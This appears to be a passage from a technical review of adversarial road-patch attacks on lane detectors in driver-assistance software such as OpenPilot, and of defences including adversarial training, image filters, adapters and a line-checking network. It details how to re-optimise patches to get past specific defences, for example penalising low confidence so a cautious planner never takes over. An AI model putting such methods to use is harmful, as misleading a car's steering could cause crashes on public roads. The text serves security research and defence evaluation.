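Adversarial training changes the detector's parameters but not the camera image, so it does not blur or erase thin lane lines before they reach the detector. It adds no delay during driving, whereas even simple filters took about two-fifths of the time OpenPilot has for each frame. However, it requires extra computing time during training and may worsen driving on roads without a patch. Only one published study appears to have tried it on lane detectors under patch attack, so most of the evidence on its benefits and drawbacks comes from related driving networks.

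### The min-max objective

The attacker adjusts the patch to raise the detector's error, and the developer adjusts the parameters to lower it. Adversarial training puts both into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A(x,p)),\,y\big)\right].$$

$A(x,p)$ is the image $x$ with patch $p$ laid on the road, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of patches the attacker may use. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging allowed patch for each image. The developer looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average of these worst-case losses.

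Chen and colleagues give the same formula with a different set, in which every pixel may change by a small amount $\epsilon$. For road patches, $\mathcal{P}$ would instead contain patterns that the DRP rules allow, which must be grey, darker than lane paint and limited to part of the patch area. The choice of set determines which perturbations the detector learns to withstand.

The correct lane positions $y$ stay the same when the patch is added. This is reasonable for a dirt pattern that leaves the real paint visible, but less so for a drawn white line, because the developer would be training the detector to ignore something that looks exactly like lane paint. A detector trained this way might miss the temporary lines that road crews paint at roadworks.

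Developers cannot solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so they search for a good patch and treat it as the worst one. Danskin's theorem, which *Elytra* (Neddo, Atindama and colleagues, 2025) invokes for this step, partly justifies the approach. If the search has found the worst patch, the developer can hold it fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the parameters as usual, and move in a direction that improves the worst case. The theorem no longer applies if the search stops at a mediocre patch, and the detector then trains against that weaker attack.

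### One training step

To harden a detector on one labelled image, a developer first chooses a region of road, such as a lane-wide rectangle that begins 7 metres ahead and is 36 metres long. The adversarial pattern in this region starts as plain asphalt grey or random dirt.

The software then projects the rectangle into the camera's view. For example, if the camera is 1.2 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels (illustrative round numbers), a patch 3.6 metres wide appears 514 pixels wide at its near edge and 84 at its far edge. The near half contains about 95% of the patch's pixels in the image. After pasting in the pattern, the software redraws the real lane lines on top.

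The detector processes the altered image, and the software computes how each element of the patch affects the error. It takes a small step in the harmful direction and pushes the result back inside the rules:

$$p \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathcal{P}}\big(p + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_p \mathcal{L}\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{\mathcal{P}}$ restores any element that has become too bright, too colourful or too different from the asphalt. This is projected gradient descent applied to a patch. The developer repeats it $K$ times with the detector's parameters held fixed.

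Only then does the detector change. With a share $\lambda$ of the training weight on clean images, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A(x,p)),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The next image meets a slightly different detector, so the search for a patch begins again.

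### Which error should the patch cause?

For a segmentation model, the obvious error to maximise in the inner search is the ordinary training loss, which measures how well the model classifies each pixel. An attacker can raise that loss by making the lines vanish without moving them. This happened in the MetaDrive simulator when Blazevic, Toch and Basic (2024), in *Highway Hijackers*, optimised patches to shift the detected lines to the left. Two of their four networks stopped finding enough of the lines instead. Training on such patches would mainly teach a detector to keep finding the lines, and would do much less to teach it to locate them accurately.

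Pixel losses also depend heavily on the background. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) tested adversarially trained networks on everyday photographs, with pixel-level changes rather than road patches. One small network classified 93.1% of pixels correctly without an attack, against 93.8% for its ordinary counterpart. Under one attack loss it still scored 92.7%, but under another it fell to 73.3%. With background pixels excluded, the worst result was 62.0%. The ordinary network fell almost to zero, so the training helped, but a developer who tried only the first loss would have thought the network nearly immune. The problem would probably be worse for lane detection, because lane lines fill so little of the image.

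Line position is a more direct target for PolyLaneNet and LaneATT, since they output coordinates. The expected road centre, which Sato and Chen used to attack four kinds of detector, is closer still to what steers the car. However, an attacker can sometimes lower this objective merely by reducing the model's confidence. The attacker and the developer also optimise different errors, since the developer still wants every line in the right place. The training may work well in practice, but Danskin's theorem no longer supports it, because the theorem assumes that both sides share one objective.

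Models that run from camera to steering through several connected modules pose a similar difficulty. According to *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024), training one module against attacks on its own loss may do little to make the whole model robust, and the planning module has the most influence on the final decision. For a lane detector, this is a reason to attack the path that the controller will follow, even though pixel loss is easier to compute.

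### Patches, clean images and cost

A detector trained against one patch size in one position may learn to ignore only patches of that size in that position. Varying the patch's length, width and starting distance should help, but each variation spreads the same amount of training over more cases. *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022) found that patches in driving scenes often affect only the part of the image around them. Such local effects can still matter for lane detection, because a patch in the lane has a lane line on either side.

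A patch's resemblance to the road also matters. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* compares conspicuous and road-like posters placed on the road surface to fool a vehicle detector. The conspicuous posters were more effective against the undefended detector, but the road-like ones held up better after the researchers fine-tuned it. In a separate trial, the researchers trained a second network to find the posters and mask them out. With this defence, attack success rates ranged from 7.1% to 32.4% for road-like posters and from 3.9% to 19.7% for conspicuous ones, depending on the distance setting. The researchers attribute the road-like posters' advantage to their resemblance to the road and their variety. A DRP pattern also resembles the road, so it may be harder for a lane detector to learn than a brightly coloured patch.

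Developers usually keep some clean images in the training set to protect normal performance. *IPG* (2025) trains object detectors against patches using half clean and half attacked images for this reason, but accuracy on clean COCO photographs still fell somewhat. Halmosi and colleagues observe that training on attacked images alone may also reduce clean accuracy. Neither result shows which ratio would suit lane detectors, so it would be sensible to try several and measure ordinary lane-keeping with each.

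The computation needed for training depends mostly on the number of patch steps. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so ten patch steps per update increase the total roughly elevenfold. Blazevic and colleagues used 250 to 500 steps per patch. At 250 steps per image, one pass through CULane's training set would take about 22 million patch steps, compared with 88,880 ordinary updates.

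*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) describes a shortcut that reuses the adversarial changes computed at the previous training step, which can be slightly out of date but still improve robustness. This approach suits road patches because the same pattern fits into many images. A developer could keep a pool of patches and improve each one a little whenever it is used, so that the patches adapt as the detector changes without having to be optimized from scratch each time.

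### Single images or whole approaches

In the replay trials, patches optimised on a single frame were far weaker than patches optimised over the whole approach. A detector trained on separate images would therefore practise mostly on the weaker kind. To train against the stronger kind, the developer would have to find one patch that works across all $T$ frames of a clip:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{clips}}\left[\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A_t(x_t,p)),\,y_t\big)\right].$$

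The subscript on $A_t$ reflects the car's changing position. A DRP attack takes about 0.9 seconds, or 18 frames, so each patch step takes about 18 times as much computation as before. If the car's position also depends on the detector's earlier output, the software has to process the frames in order rather than in parallel.

Sequences would also fix a weakness of the single-image step, where the far half of the patch covers so few pixels that it provides little gradient information. That half grows in the image as the car approaches, so the search can improve it. Using separate images with random shifts and rotations would take less computation, but the weak single-frame patches in the replay trials were already made that way. Sequences are harder to avoid for detectors with memory, such as OpenPilot's, because an attack on one frame can affect their output on the next.

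### The MetaDrive result

The one direct test is in *Securing the Lane*, a 2025 workshop paper from Graz University of Technology. It evaluates Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and adversarial training as defenses for four segmentation networks in MetaDrive: SCNN, ResNet-50, the compact ERFNet, and RESA, a faster relative of SCNN that also passes information across the image. According to the abstract, noise and adversarial training significantly reduced attack success without compromising accuracy, while blur fell short of expectations.

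The abstract gives no success rates or accuracies, so "significantly" could describe a fall from 98% to either 10% or 70%. It also leaves open whether the researchers added the noise in training or at run time, how many steps their adversarial training used, and whether they made new patches for the hardened detectors or reused those already tested on the original networks.

The result is a little surprising because Blazevic and colleagues had earlier called the benefit of adversarial training questionable in *Highway Hijackers*, where they proposed testing Gaussian data augmentation (training on noisy images). TU Graz's *Robust Perception at the Edge* now offers a student project to test defences against printed patches on a small model car.

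### Why would noise help here and not in the DRP trial?

In the trial of five filters on OpenPilot, Gaussian noise stopped almost no attacks at settings that did not disrupt normal driving. The difference has several possible explanations, and the failure of blur in MetaDrive helps distinguish between them.

The type of patch could explain the result. The DRP search blurs its patches and keeps them grey and dirt-like. *Highway Hijackers* adapts an attack from object detection and does not describe limiting its patches to a dirt-like appearance, so they may depend more on fine detail that noise can mask. But blur removes fine detail more thoroughly than noise does, so if fine detail explained the result, blur should have worked at least as well, unless it also removed the lane lines.

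A similar objection applies to attack strength. The 2024 patches were optimised on one camera frame, and when the researchers rendered them on the simulated road, their success rate against undefended networks ranged from 21% to 98%. Almost any disturbance might help against such patches, yet blur apparently did not help much. Weaker attacks probably explain part of the difference, since there was less to defend against from the start.

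The definition of a successful attack also differs. In DRP trials, an attack succeeds if the car leaves its lane within 2.5 seconds. In *Highway Hijackers*, an attack also succeeds if the software finds fewer than two lines in more than half of the last 20 simulation steps. The car brakes when the software finds none. A defence could score well by preventing these detection failures, even if it did nothing against attacks that make the detected lane bend gradually to one side. If the 2025 study kept this definition, its success rates and those of the DRP trial measure partly different things.

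The 2024 networks were trained on CULane's photographs and sometimes misread lanes in MetaDrive even without a patch. If the 2025 researchers adversarially trained their networks on MetaDrive images, as *Highway Hijackers* had suggested, the networks would also have adapted to the simulator's roads. That could improve lane-keeping with and without an attack, and it would explain why accuracy did not fall. Training a second copy of each network on clean MetaDrive images would show how much of the gain came from this adaptation alone.

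The best explanation is that the noise was added during training. In the DRP trial, an unchanged detector received noisy images at run time, and the broad pattern of the patch survived. A detector retrained on noisy images has different parameters and may have learned to rely on larger, steadier features of the road. All the results make sense if the group followed its own suggestion of Gaussian data augmentation and applied blur only at run time. The abstract does not confirm this, but work on a different OpenPilot task gives it some support.

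### Retraining OpenPilot's distance estimates

Chen and colleagues also retrained Supercombo, the OpenPilot model whose distance estimates they had attacked, on sets of 9,600 attacked video frames. They used four attacks: Gaussian noise; FGSM, which takes a single gradient step; Auto-PGD, which takes many steps of adjusted size; and CAP-Attack, which updates a patch on the car ahead from frame to frame. One training set used Gaussian noise, and another mixed frames from all four attacks.

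| Average distance error, in metres | Auto-PGD, car within 20 m | Auto-PGD, car at 60–80 m | Random noise, car at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 34.45 | 8.49 | 0.14 |
| Trained on Gaussian noise | 7.43 | 7.01 | not reported |
| Trained on FGSM | 16.83 | 3.97 | −0.20 |
| Trained on CAP-Attack | 7.78 | 5.10 | −1.43 |
| Trained on all four | 5.84 | 1.47 | −43.04 |

At close range, training on random noise removed almost as much error as training on a mixture of attacks, and far more than the median or bit-depth filters, which left errors of more than 25 metres. Adding noise during training can therefore help much more than the results of adding it at run time in the DRP trial might suggest. Training on noise helped much less with distant cars, where the error fell only from 8.49 to 7.01 metres.

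The last column again roughly shows how much accuracy is lost when there is no real attack. Training on FGSM left the estimate almost unchanged, and training on CAP-Attack made distant cars seem 1.43 metres nearer. The figure of −43.04 metres for mixed training is harder to accept. It would put a car 70 metres away at about 27 metres, which could trigger hard braking on a clear road. Chen and colleagues take it as evidence that robustness at close range reduces accuracy further away. But the same model was off by only 0.16 to 1.47 metres at that distance under the three stronger attacks, so a misprint or a fault in one test run seems at least as likely. The comparison includes no unaltered frames, which would have settled the matter.

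These gains are probably overstated. The researchers tested the retrained models on stored attacks and did not generate new ones against the new parameters, so by the stricter definition, this training on attacked images is only partly adversarial training. For the mixed model, they drew training and test frames at random from the attacked frames. Neighbouring video frames look almost identical, so the model may have been trained on a near-copy of each test frame.

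Retraining might also make a stored attack fail simply because the model has changed. The proper control is a copy of the model trained for just as long on clean frames, but the study does not report one. Clean retraining alone does not seem to protect lane detectors, since the fine-tuning in the supplement to *Towards Driving Oriented Metric* (2022) left three of the four models more vulnerable.

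Training a detector on one kind of attack can make it more vulnerable to another, as happened with stop signs. Chen and colleagues retrained a sign detector on RP₂, an attack designed to work as stickers on a real sign. Under FGSM attacks, its average precision was 40.8%, compared with 72.7% for the original detector. Under RP₂ attacks, every retrained detector found a larger share of the signs than the original but had lower average precision, including the one whose mixed training set contained RP₂ images. A lane detector trained only on dirt patterns could easily become worse at handling drawn lines.

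### Steering networks that lost the road

The best evidence on the drawbacks of adversarial training in driving comes from Lechner and colleagues, who trained networks to predict the road's curvature from a camera image. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they computed fresh attacks throughout training. The attack could change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ brightness levels out of 255, and they trained separate networks with $\varepsilon$ ranging from 0 (ordinary training) to 8.

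They then let each network steer in VISTA, a simulator built from recorded driving data. Each network drove 200 times in conditions that appeared in its training data (summer and winter) and 200 times in conditions that did not (autumn and night). They counted a run as a crash if the car left the road.

Most of the ordinary networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. At the larger training budgets, no network could drive safely, even without an attack. Larger convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes the image as a sequence of small squares, performed better than the baseline. In autumn and at night, adversarial training worsened the performance of every design. These results broadly confirm the title of an earlier paper, *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021).

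A performance drop of that kind would be disastrous for lane centering, but it is uncertain how much of it would carry over to lane detectors. The baseline had only 440,000 parameters, fewer than any lane detector described so far. It also learned from one curvature value per image, whereas a lane detector learns from the full position of every line. The attacks covered the whole image, including the lane lines, which a DRP patch does not alter. However, the strongest patterns in DRP patches change the road by about 51 levels, more than six times the largest budget in the trial. Training on $\varepsilon = 8$ would already reduce performance considerably and might still not make a detector robust to the patch.

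The trial also measured only normal driving, so it does not estimate how many crashes the training would prevent under attack. Lechner and colleagues measured performance under attack on a different task, recognising hand gestures that control a robot. Adversarial training with a budget of 2 raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 2.3% to 55.3%, but lowered its accuracy on new clean images from 93.5% to 76.0%. They conclude that the losses outweigh the improvements by an order of magnitude.

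Their largest gesture model, a vision transformer with 304 million parameters, doesn't fit that conclusion well. It was trained with a budget of 8 and additional disturbances to its weights, and scored 89.7% under attack and 88.9% on clean images. The same network without adversarial training scored 85.9% on clean images, and the best ordinary model of any size scored 94.1%. The adversarially trained model was therefore at most about 5 points worse on clean images, while being far more robust. Its clean score is well above the 80% that the researchers treat as acceptable on the new images.

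Size may therefore be the real obstacle for lane detectors. Lechner and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a model needs at least $nd$ parameters to fit $n$ examples smoothly when each has $d$ input values. CULane's training images, shrunk to the 160 by 48 colour pixels used in VISTA, would require

$$88{,}880 \times (160 \times 48 \times 3) \approx 2 \text{ billion}$$

parameters. Real road images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, so this figure is surely too high. But the three OpenPilot detectors in the DRP study had at most 4.2 million parameters, and a network seventy times that size, like the gesture model, would be difficult to run on a device comparable to a smartphone.

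### Small updates in place of retraining

Even a developer who can afford adversarial training may not want to repeat it for every new patch that turns up on the road. Neddo and colleagues propose releasing small security updates, as software companies do. They freeze the network and train an adapter beside it, using a method called low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix $W$ with $u$ rows and $v$ columns, the adapter adds

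$$\Delta W = AB,$$

where $A$ has $u$ rows and $r$ columns, and $B$ has $r$ rows and $v$ columns. Training adjusts $r(u+v)$ numbers, where full retraining would adjust $uv$. With $r = 16$ and a matrix of 768 by 768, that is about 25,000 numbers where there were 590,000. Neddo and colleagues report a 99.7% reduction in trained parameters and training up to 15 times as fast.

The idea was tested on two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, that classify traffic signs cropped from street photographs. PGD changes the whole image slightly, while the square and circular patches are more visible patterns placed at random on the sign.

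| Accuracy (ViT / Swin) | No attack | PGD | Square patch | Circular patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 97.7% / 97.7% | 75.1% / 89.0% | 89.1% / 76.3% | 94.3% / 84.5% |
| PGD adapter | 99.0% / 99.3% | 98.4% / 99.1% | 93.9% / 86.7% | 97.5% / 91.7% |
| Square-patch adapter | 99.0% / 99.5% | 75.8% / 95.5% | 98.5% / 98.8% | 98.7% / 99.1% |
| Five adapters merged | 59.3% / 45.7% | 53.1% / 48.7% | 52.3% / 38.4% | 54.4% / 40.1% |
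| Five adapters trained in sequence | 99.4% / 99.6% | 98.8% / 99.3% | 98.7% / 98.8% | 99.2% / 99.2% |

Training against PGD, which takes less compute than patch training, protected against square patches about half as well as training on the patches themselves. Training on square patches also protected very well against circular ones, which is encouraging for developers who cannot predict the exact shape of a road patch. Patch training barely improved ViT's accuracy under PGD, which also serves as a control by showing that changing ViT's parameters was not enough to break a stored PGD attack. The control does not hold for Swin, whose accuracy under PGD rose by 6.5 points.

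The single adapters improved accuracy without an attack, whereas Lechner and colleagues found large losses. The original classifiers may have benefited from more training. The task was also easier because Neddo and colleagues generated their attacks once, against the network without an adapter, and did not update them as the adapter learned.

Merging separately trained adapters ruined both networks, but training each new adapter on top of the previous ones worked in both orders tried. A manufacturer would therefore have to release updates in a fixed sequence, and drivers could not choose which ones to install. Nobody appears to have tried this method on a lane detector, and Neddo and colleagues tested only digital attacks. An adapter trained on a photographed road patch might behave differently, because it would have to correct the positions of whole lines without reducing the detector's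 ordinary steering accuracy.

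## Patches re-optimised against a known defence

Most defence results so far come from attacks made before the defence was in place, so they don't show whether a patch re-optimised against that defence would work just as well.

Suppose a toy detector places the lane centre at $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the brightness of two areas of road. With weights of $(1, 0)$, an attacker who brightens the first area by 0.2 moves the predicted centre by 0.2. If retraining changes the weights to $(0, 1)$, the old patch does nothing, but brightening the second area by 0.2 now moves the predicted centre just as far. The defence would look perfect in a test that used only the old patch, even though retraining only moved the weakness from the first area to the second.

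An adaptive attack searches for weak points in a specific defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from one leading conference, whose designers all claimed they could withstand an attacker with full knowledge. They broke six completely and a seventh partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen more, although nearly all the designers had already run adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

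### Optimising through a filter

A filter $g$ in front of a detector $f$ makes a combined system, $f(g(x))$. To optimise a patch against this system, the attacker needs to know how each part of the patch affects the error after filtering. If the filter is smooth, the attacker can compute this effect with the chain rule.

Gaussian blur is the easiest defence to optimise a patch against. Each blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours, so the gradient flows back to them with the same weights, and the search moves towards shapes broad enough to survive the blur. Median blur sends the gradient to the pixel whose value it kept, and an autoencoder has gradients throughout because it is a neural network. The autoencoder filter in the DRP trial came from the MagNet defence, which Carlini and Wagner had already broken in 2017.

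JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction both round numbers, so the chain rule gives a gradient of zero, which cannot guide the search for a better patch. At 3 bits, for example, asphalt with a brightness of 0.45 and asphalt at 0.46 both become 3/7, or about 0.43.

Athalye and colleagues get round this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real filter forwards but substitutes a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. If the filter leaves the image looking much the same, the attacker can simply pretend that it did nothing:

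$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Each search step is slightly wrong, so the search may need more steps. The search still beat the JPEG and bit-depth filters from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, and the attacked classifier always gave the wrong answer that the attackers had chosen.

Coarse rounding could help someone attacking a lane detector. Raising the asphalt from 0.45 to 0.51 moves it to the next level, 4/7, so a change of 0.06 on the road becomes a change of 0.14 in the detector's input. Daylight varies too much to rely on such a small adjustment, so the attacker would have to optimise over a range of brightness levels. JPEG at quality 1 is harder to attack because it changes the image too much for the "did nothing" approximation. A function that averages each 8-by-8 block would probably be a better substitute,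 since JPEG preserves little else at that setting.

### Averaging over random defences

Added noise differs from frame to frame, so a gradient that is right for one frame's noise may be wrong for the next. The answer is expectation over transformation, which the DRP researchers' single-frame patches used for random shifts and rotations. The attacker draws $n$ samples of noise, $r_1$ to $r_n$, and averages:

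$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x+r),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x\,\mathcal{L}(f(x+r_i),y).$$

Ten samples were enough against one randomised classifier. Another defence resized and padded each image at random, much like the randomisation that Chen and colleagues tried on OpenPilot. Athalye and colleagues cut the defended classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero with the kind of stronger attack that the defence's designers had dismissed as computationally impossible.

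Taking ten noise samples for each of the 18 frames in a typical DRP attack would require 180 gradients per step. This is slow, but the attacker can prepare the patch in advance, and Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten times as long does not make a defence more robust. They also list five warning signs that a defence is only obscuring its gradients, such as black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a noise defence can obscure its gradients without showing any of these signs.

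Filters that rebuild the image in many steps, such as diffusion models, are harder to attack because gradients tend to vanish or explode over those steps. BPDA cut the accuracy of a classifier protected by one such filter, PixelDefend, to 9%, compared with the 46% its designers had claimed. Against Defense-GAN, a similar filter, the attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

Newer results for object detectors are also mixed. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), adaptive patches easily bypassed a defence called SAC but hardly affected another called PAD. The diffusion-based DIFFender held up better than NutNet, which uses a different generative model. The paper argues that PAD's complexity and DIFFender's randomness make the attack hard to optimise. That may be true, but designers said much the same about several of the filters that Athalye and colleagues broke.

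### Attacking a retrained detector

An attacker can re-optimise a patch against an adversarially trained detector by running the usual search on its new parameters, because the defence adds no filter to bypass. The attack's success depends on whether that search is stronger than the one used in training.

Adversarial training has the best record of the defences described here. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for the standard version, which kept 47% accuracy on small photographs when an attack could change every pixel by about 8 levels out of 256. They also tested a model that combined adversarial training with a coarse encoding of the pixels. Its designers had trained it on a comparatively weak attack and claimed 80% accuracy, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the result for adversarial training alone.

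A lane detector trained on single-frame patches could fail in the same way against a patch optimised over a whole approach. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore warn against testing a model only with the attack used to train it. For a lane detector, a tester could change the patch's size and starting distance, switch from the expected-road-centre objective to the lane-bending one, and run the drawn-line search, which needs no gradients. It is also useful to test patches made for other models. If they fool the hardened detector more often than patches made for it, the search was at fault, as it was when lines made for LaneATT fooled PolyLaneNet far more often than PolyLaneNet's own.

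### What would count as surviving?

A convincing test of a hardened lane detector would fix the limits on the patch in advance, give the attacker the finished system, and count the best attack in each scenario. With $N$ scenarios and a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, the success rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{attack } a \text{ succeeds in scenario } s\big].$$

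Suppose one kind of patch works in 40 of 80 scenarios and another works in the other 40. Each succeeds 50% of the time, but an attacker who can choose the one that works in each scenario succeeds in all 80.

The attack needs checking too. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of optimisation steps. If the success rate rises, the search stopped too early. They also recommend loosening the limits until the attack always works. On a road, that could mean allowing the pattern to be as bright as lane paint, then letting it cover the real lines. If the detector still finds the lane when the attacker can repaint the whole road, the attack probably has a bug.

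A detector would pass if the attack success rate stayed low throughout these tests and the car still drove as well as before when no patch was present. No successes in 80 independent scenarios would put the true rate below about 4%, with 95% confidence. The 80 DRP scenarios use only 40 clips, so the limit would be closer to 7%. A smaller improvement could still be useful. A defence that cut adaptive attack success from 97.5% to 30% without worsening normal driving would be much better than anything in the filter trial.

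### A second network that checks each line

Only one published study appears to include an adaptive test of a lane detection defence. In *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021) leave the detector unchanged and add a small network after it that classifies each detected line as real or not.

The software fits a curve to the detected line. At each point along the curve, it takes a short row of pixels running across the line and stacks these rows into a small image, in which a real line looks much the same whether or not the road bends. A three-layer network then labels the image real or fake.

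Xu and colleagues trained this network on real lines from TuSimple and on fake lines that start on a real one and veer away with distance. They also trained it adversarially, with a heavier penalty for missing a fake line.

They placed the checker behind LaneNet, a segmentation model, and attacked TuSimple's test images using projected gradient descent. In the bounded attack, every pixel could change by up to 8 levels out of 255. The other two attacks used square patches with no limit on colour. The fixed patch covered 100 by 100 pixels of a 512-by-288 image, like a sticker on the lens. The variable patch shrank with distance, like a square about 0.9 metres wide lying on the road.

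Each of the three attacks had a non-adaptive version, which targeted only LaneNet, and an adaptive version. The straightening step blocks the gradient, so the adaptive attack works in two stages. It first makes LaneNet detect a chosen fake line, then alters the straightened image of that line until the checker accepts it and copies the altered pixels back into the scene.

| Share of fake lines accepted | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, checker set to 1% false alarms |
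|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded change to every pixel | 3.9% | 9.8% | 49.6% |
| Fixed patch | 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Variable patch | 1.7% | 2.3% | 9.9% |

In the first two columns, the checker wrongly rejected 3.9 to 5.3% of real lines. It caught about 96% of fakes from the non-adaptive bounded attack, 90% from the adaptive one and at least 98% from patches. The system slowed from 29.8 to 27 frames per second.

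A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for driving. With two lines and 20 frames a second, the checker would reject a real line twice a second on average. At 1%, it would do so every 2.5 seconds but would also accept half the fakes from the adaptive bounded attack. The car could wait for several rejections in a row, since a road patch has to fool the detector for a dozen or more frames. But neighbouring frames look so alike that false alarms would probably come in runs too. Xu and colleagues tested separate images and did not say what the car should do after an alarm.

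The adaptive attack was also weaker than it could have been, because changes made in one stage can undo the effect of the other. When Xu and colleagues repeated the two stages up to four times, the share of accepted fakes fell from 9.8% to 4.4%, although extra rounds should not make a sound attack less successful.

The differentiable attack they suggest as future work may not be hard to build. If the attacker holds the target curve fixed, straightening only copies pixels from known positions, so gradients can pass through it. The attacker could then optimise against LaneNet and the checker together, following Tramèr and colleagues' advice to attack the whole defence wherever possible.

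The 98% figure makes the patch results look more impressive than they are. Without the checker, the overlap between the detected lines and the attacker's target averaged only 0.205 for the fixed patch and 0.082 for the variable one, against 0.720 for the bounded attack (1 would be a perfect match). For the patch tests, Xu and colleagues straightened the image along the attacker's target line, whatever LaneNet had detected. The checker was therefore often given bare road, which is easy to reject. A DRP patch covers at least 150 times the area of the variable patch and can bend whole lines.

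Even so, this kind of check could make a dirt pattern harder to design. A bent line would need something resembling paint along its whole length, but the DRP rules keep the pattern darker than paint, so the attacker might have to give up part of the disguise. A drawn white line would probably pass, since it looks just like the lines the checker learned to accept.

### Which lane defences have faced an adaptive attack?

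No further adaptive test of a lane defence appears to have been published between 2024 and 2026. *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, from the University of Waterloo, is a possible exception. It applies adversarial training to the module that predicts steering. The hardened module was much less sensitive to gradient-based attacks and drove more safely in closed loop, but it is unclear from the abstract whether the attacks were recomputed for the hardened module's parameters.

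The table covers defences against deliberate attacks. It omits the training method of Zhang and colleagues, which targets natural illusions such as shadows and tyre marks, because these do not change in response to a defence. "Unclear" means the answer is unknown, not "no".

| Study | Defence | Attack used | Adaptive? | Benign cost reported? | Driving outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | Five image filters | DRP patches made for the unfiltered detector | No | Yes | Yes, in replay |
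| Xu and colleagues | Network that checks each line | Bounded pixel changes and small patches | Yes, in two stages | Yes | No |
| *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* | Cautious planning and control | DRP patch | None found | Unclear | Yes, in simulation |
| *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* | Image filters and lane tracking | Strips of light | No | No | No |
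| *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* | Safety features and driver intervention | Errors injected into the model's output | No | Unclear | Yes, in simulation |
| *Securing the Lane* | Noise, blur and adversarial training | Patches in MetaDrive | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping* | Adversarial training of the steering module | Gradient-based changes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, in closed loop |

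No study in the table clearly combines an adaptive attack with a driving outcome. Xu and colleagues ran an adaptive attack but did not use the result to steer a car. The studies that measured driving mostly relied on existing patches or injected errors.

Some of these defences look easy to test properly. The cautious planner in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* takes over when the detector's confidence drops, as it does near a DRP patch. It then allows for more uncertainty about where the lines are, and it can reuse the most confident output from the last seven frames. An attacker could add a penalty for low confidence to the lane-bending objective $F$ and maximise

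$$F - \mu\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(0,\ \tau - c_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the confidence in frame $t$, $\tau$ is the level that triggers the planner, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. If some patch can bend the lane while keeping confidence above $\tau$, the planner never takes over. If no such patch turns up after a thorough search, that would be good evidence for the defence.

The shadow attack would be even simpler to adapt. Its genetic algorithm varies only the length, width, sideways position and angle of a strip of light, and needs no gradients. The attacker could put the filter in front of the detector and rerun the same search.

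### Do real roads limit adaptation?

A developer might object that these methods assume an unrealistically capable attacker. A real patch has to look harmless, work on many different cars, and work against software whose version the attacker may not know. Each requirement makes an attack harder, and a defence adds another constraint.

In the DRP results, the faintest patches worked almost as well as bolder ones against the unprotected detector. This suggests that an attacker facing a defence could use a bolder pattern and still stay within the range that Sato and colleagues tested.

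A fixed patch also works under more varied conditions than one might expect. Sato and colleagues photographed one printed miniature patch under 12 lighting conditions and from 45 camera positions. In every case OpenPilot output a steering angle of at least 20° to the left, compared with about 1° to the right without the patch. But the detector had no defence, and making one pattern that also works through a filter might be much harder. The patch does not have to work on every car, though, because one that fools a single common model could still cause crashes on a busy road.

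Not knowing the software version is a weaker obstacle to an attacker. Patches transfer only partly between versions, but an attacker can optimise one patch against several versions at once, just as they would average over random noise. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret as part of a defence only if the defender can easily replace it and attackers cannot extract it, and a detector in a car on public sale meets that standard poorly.

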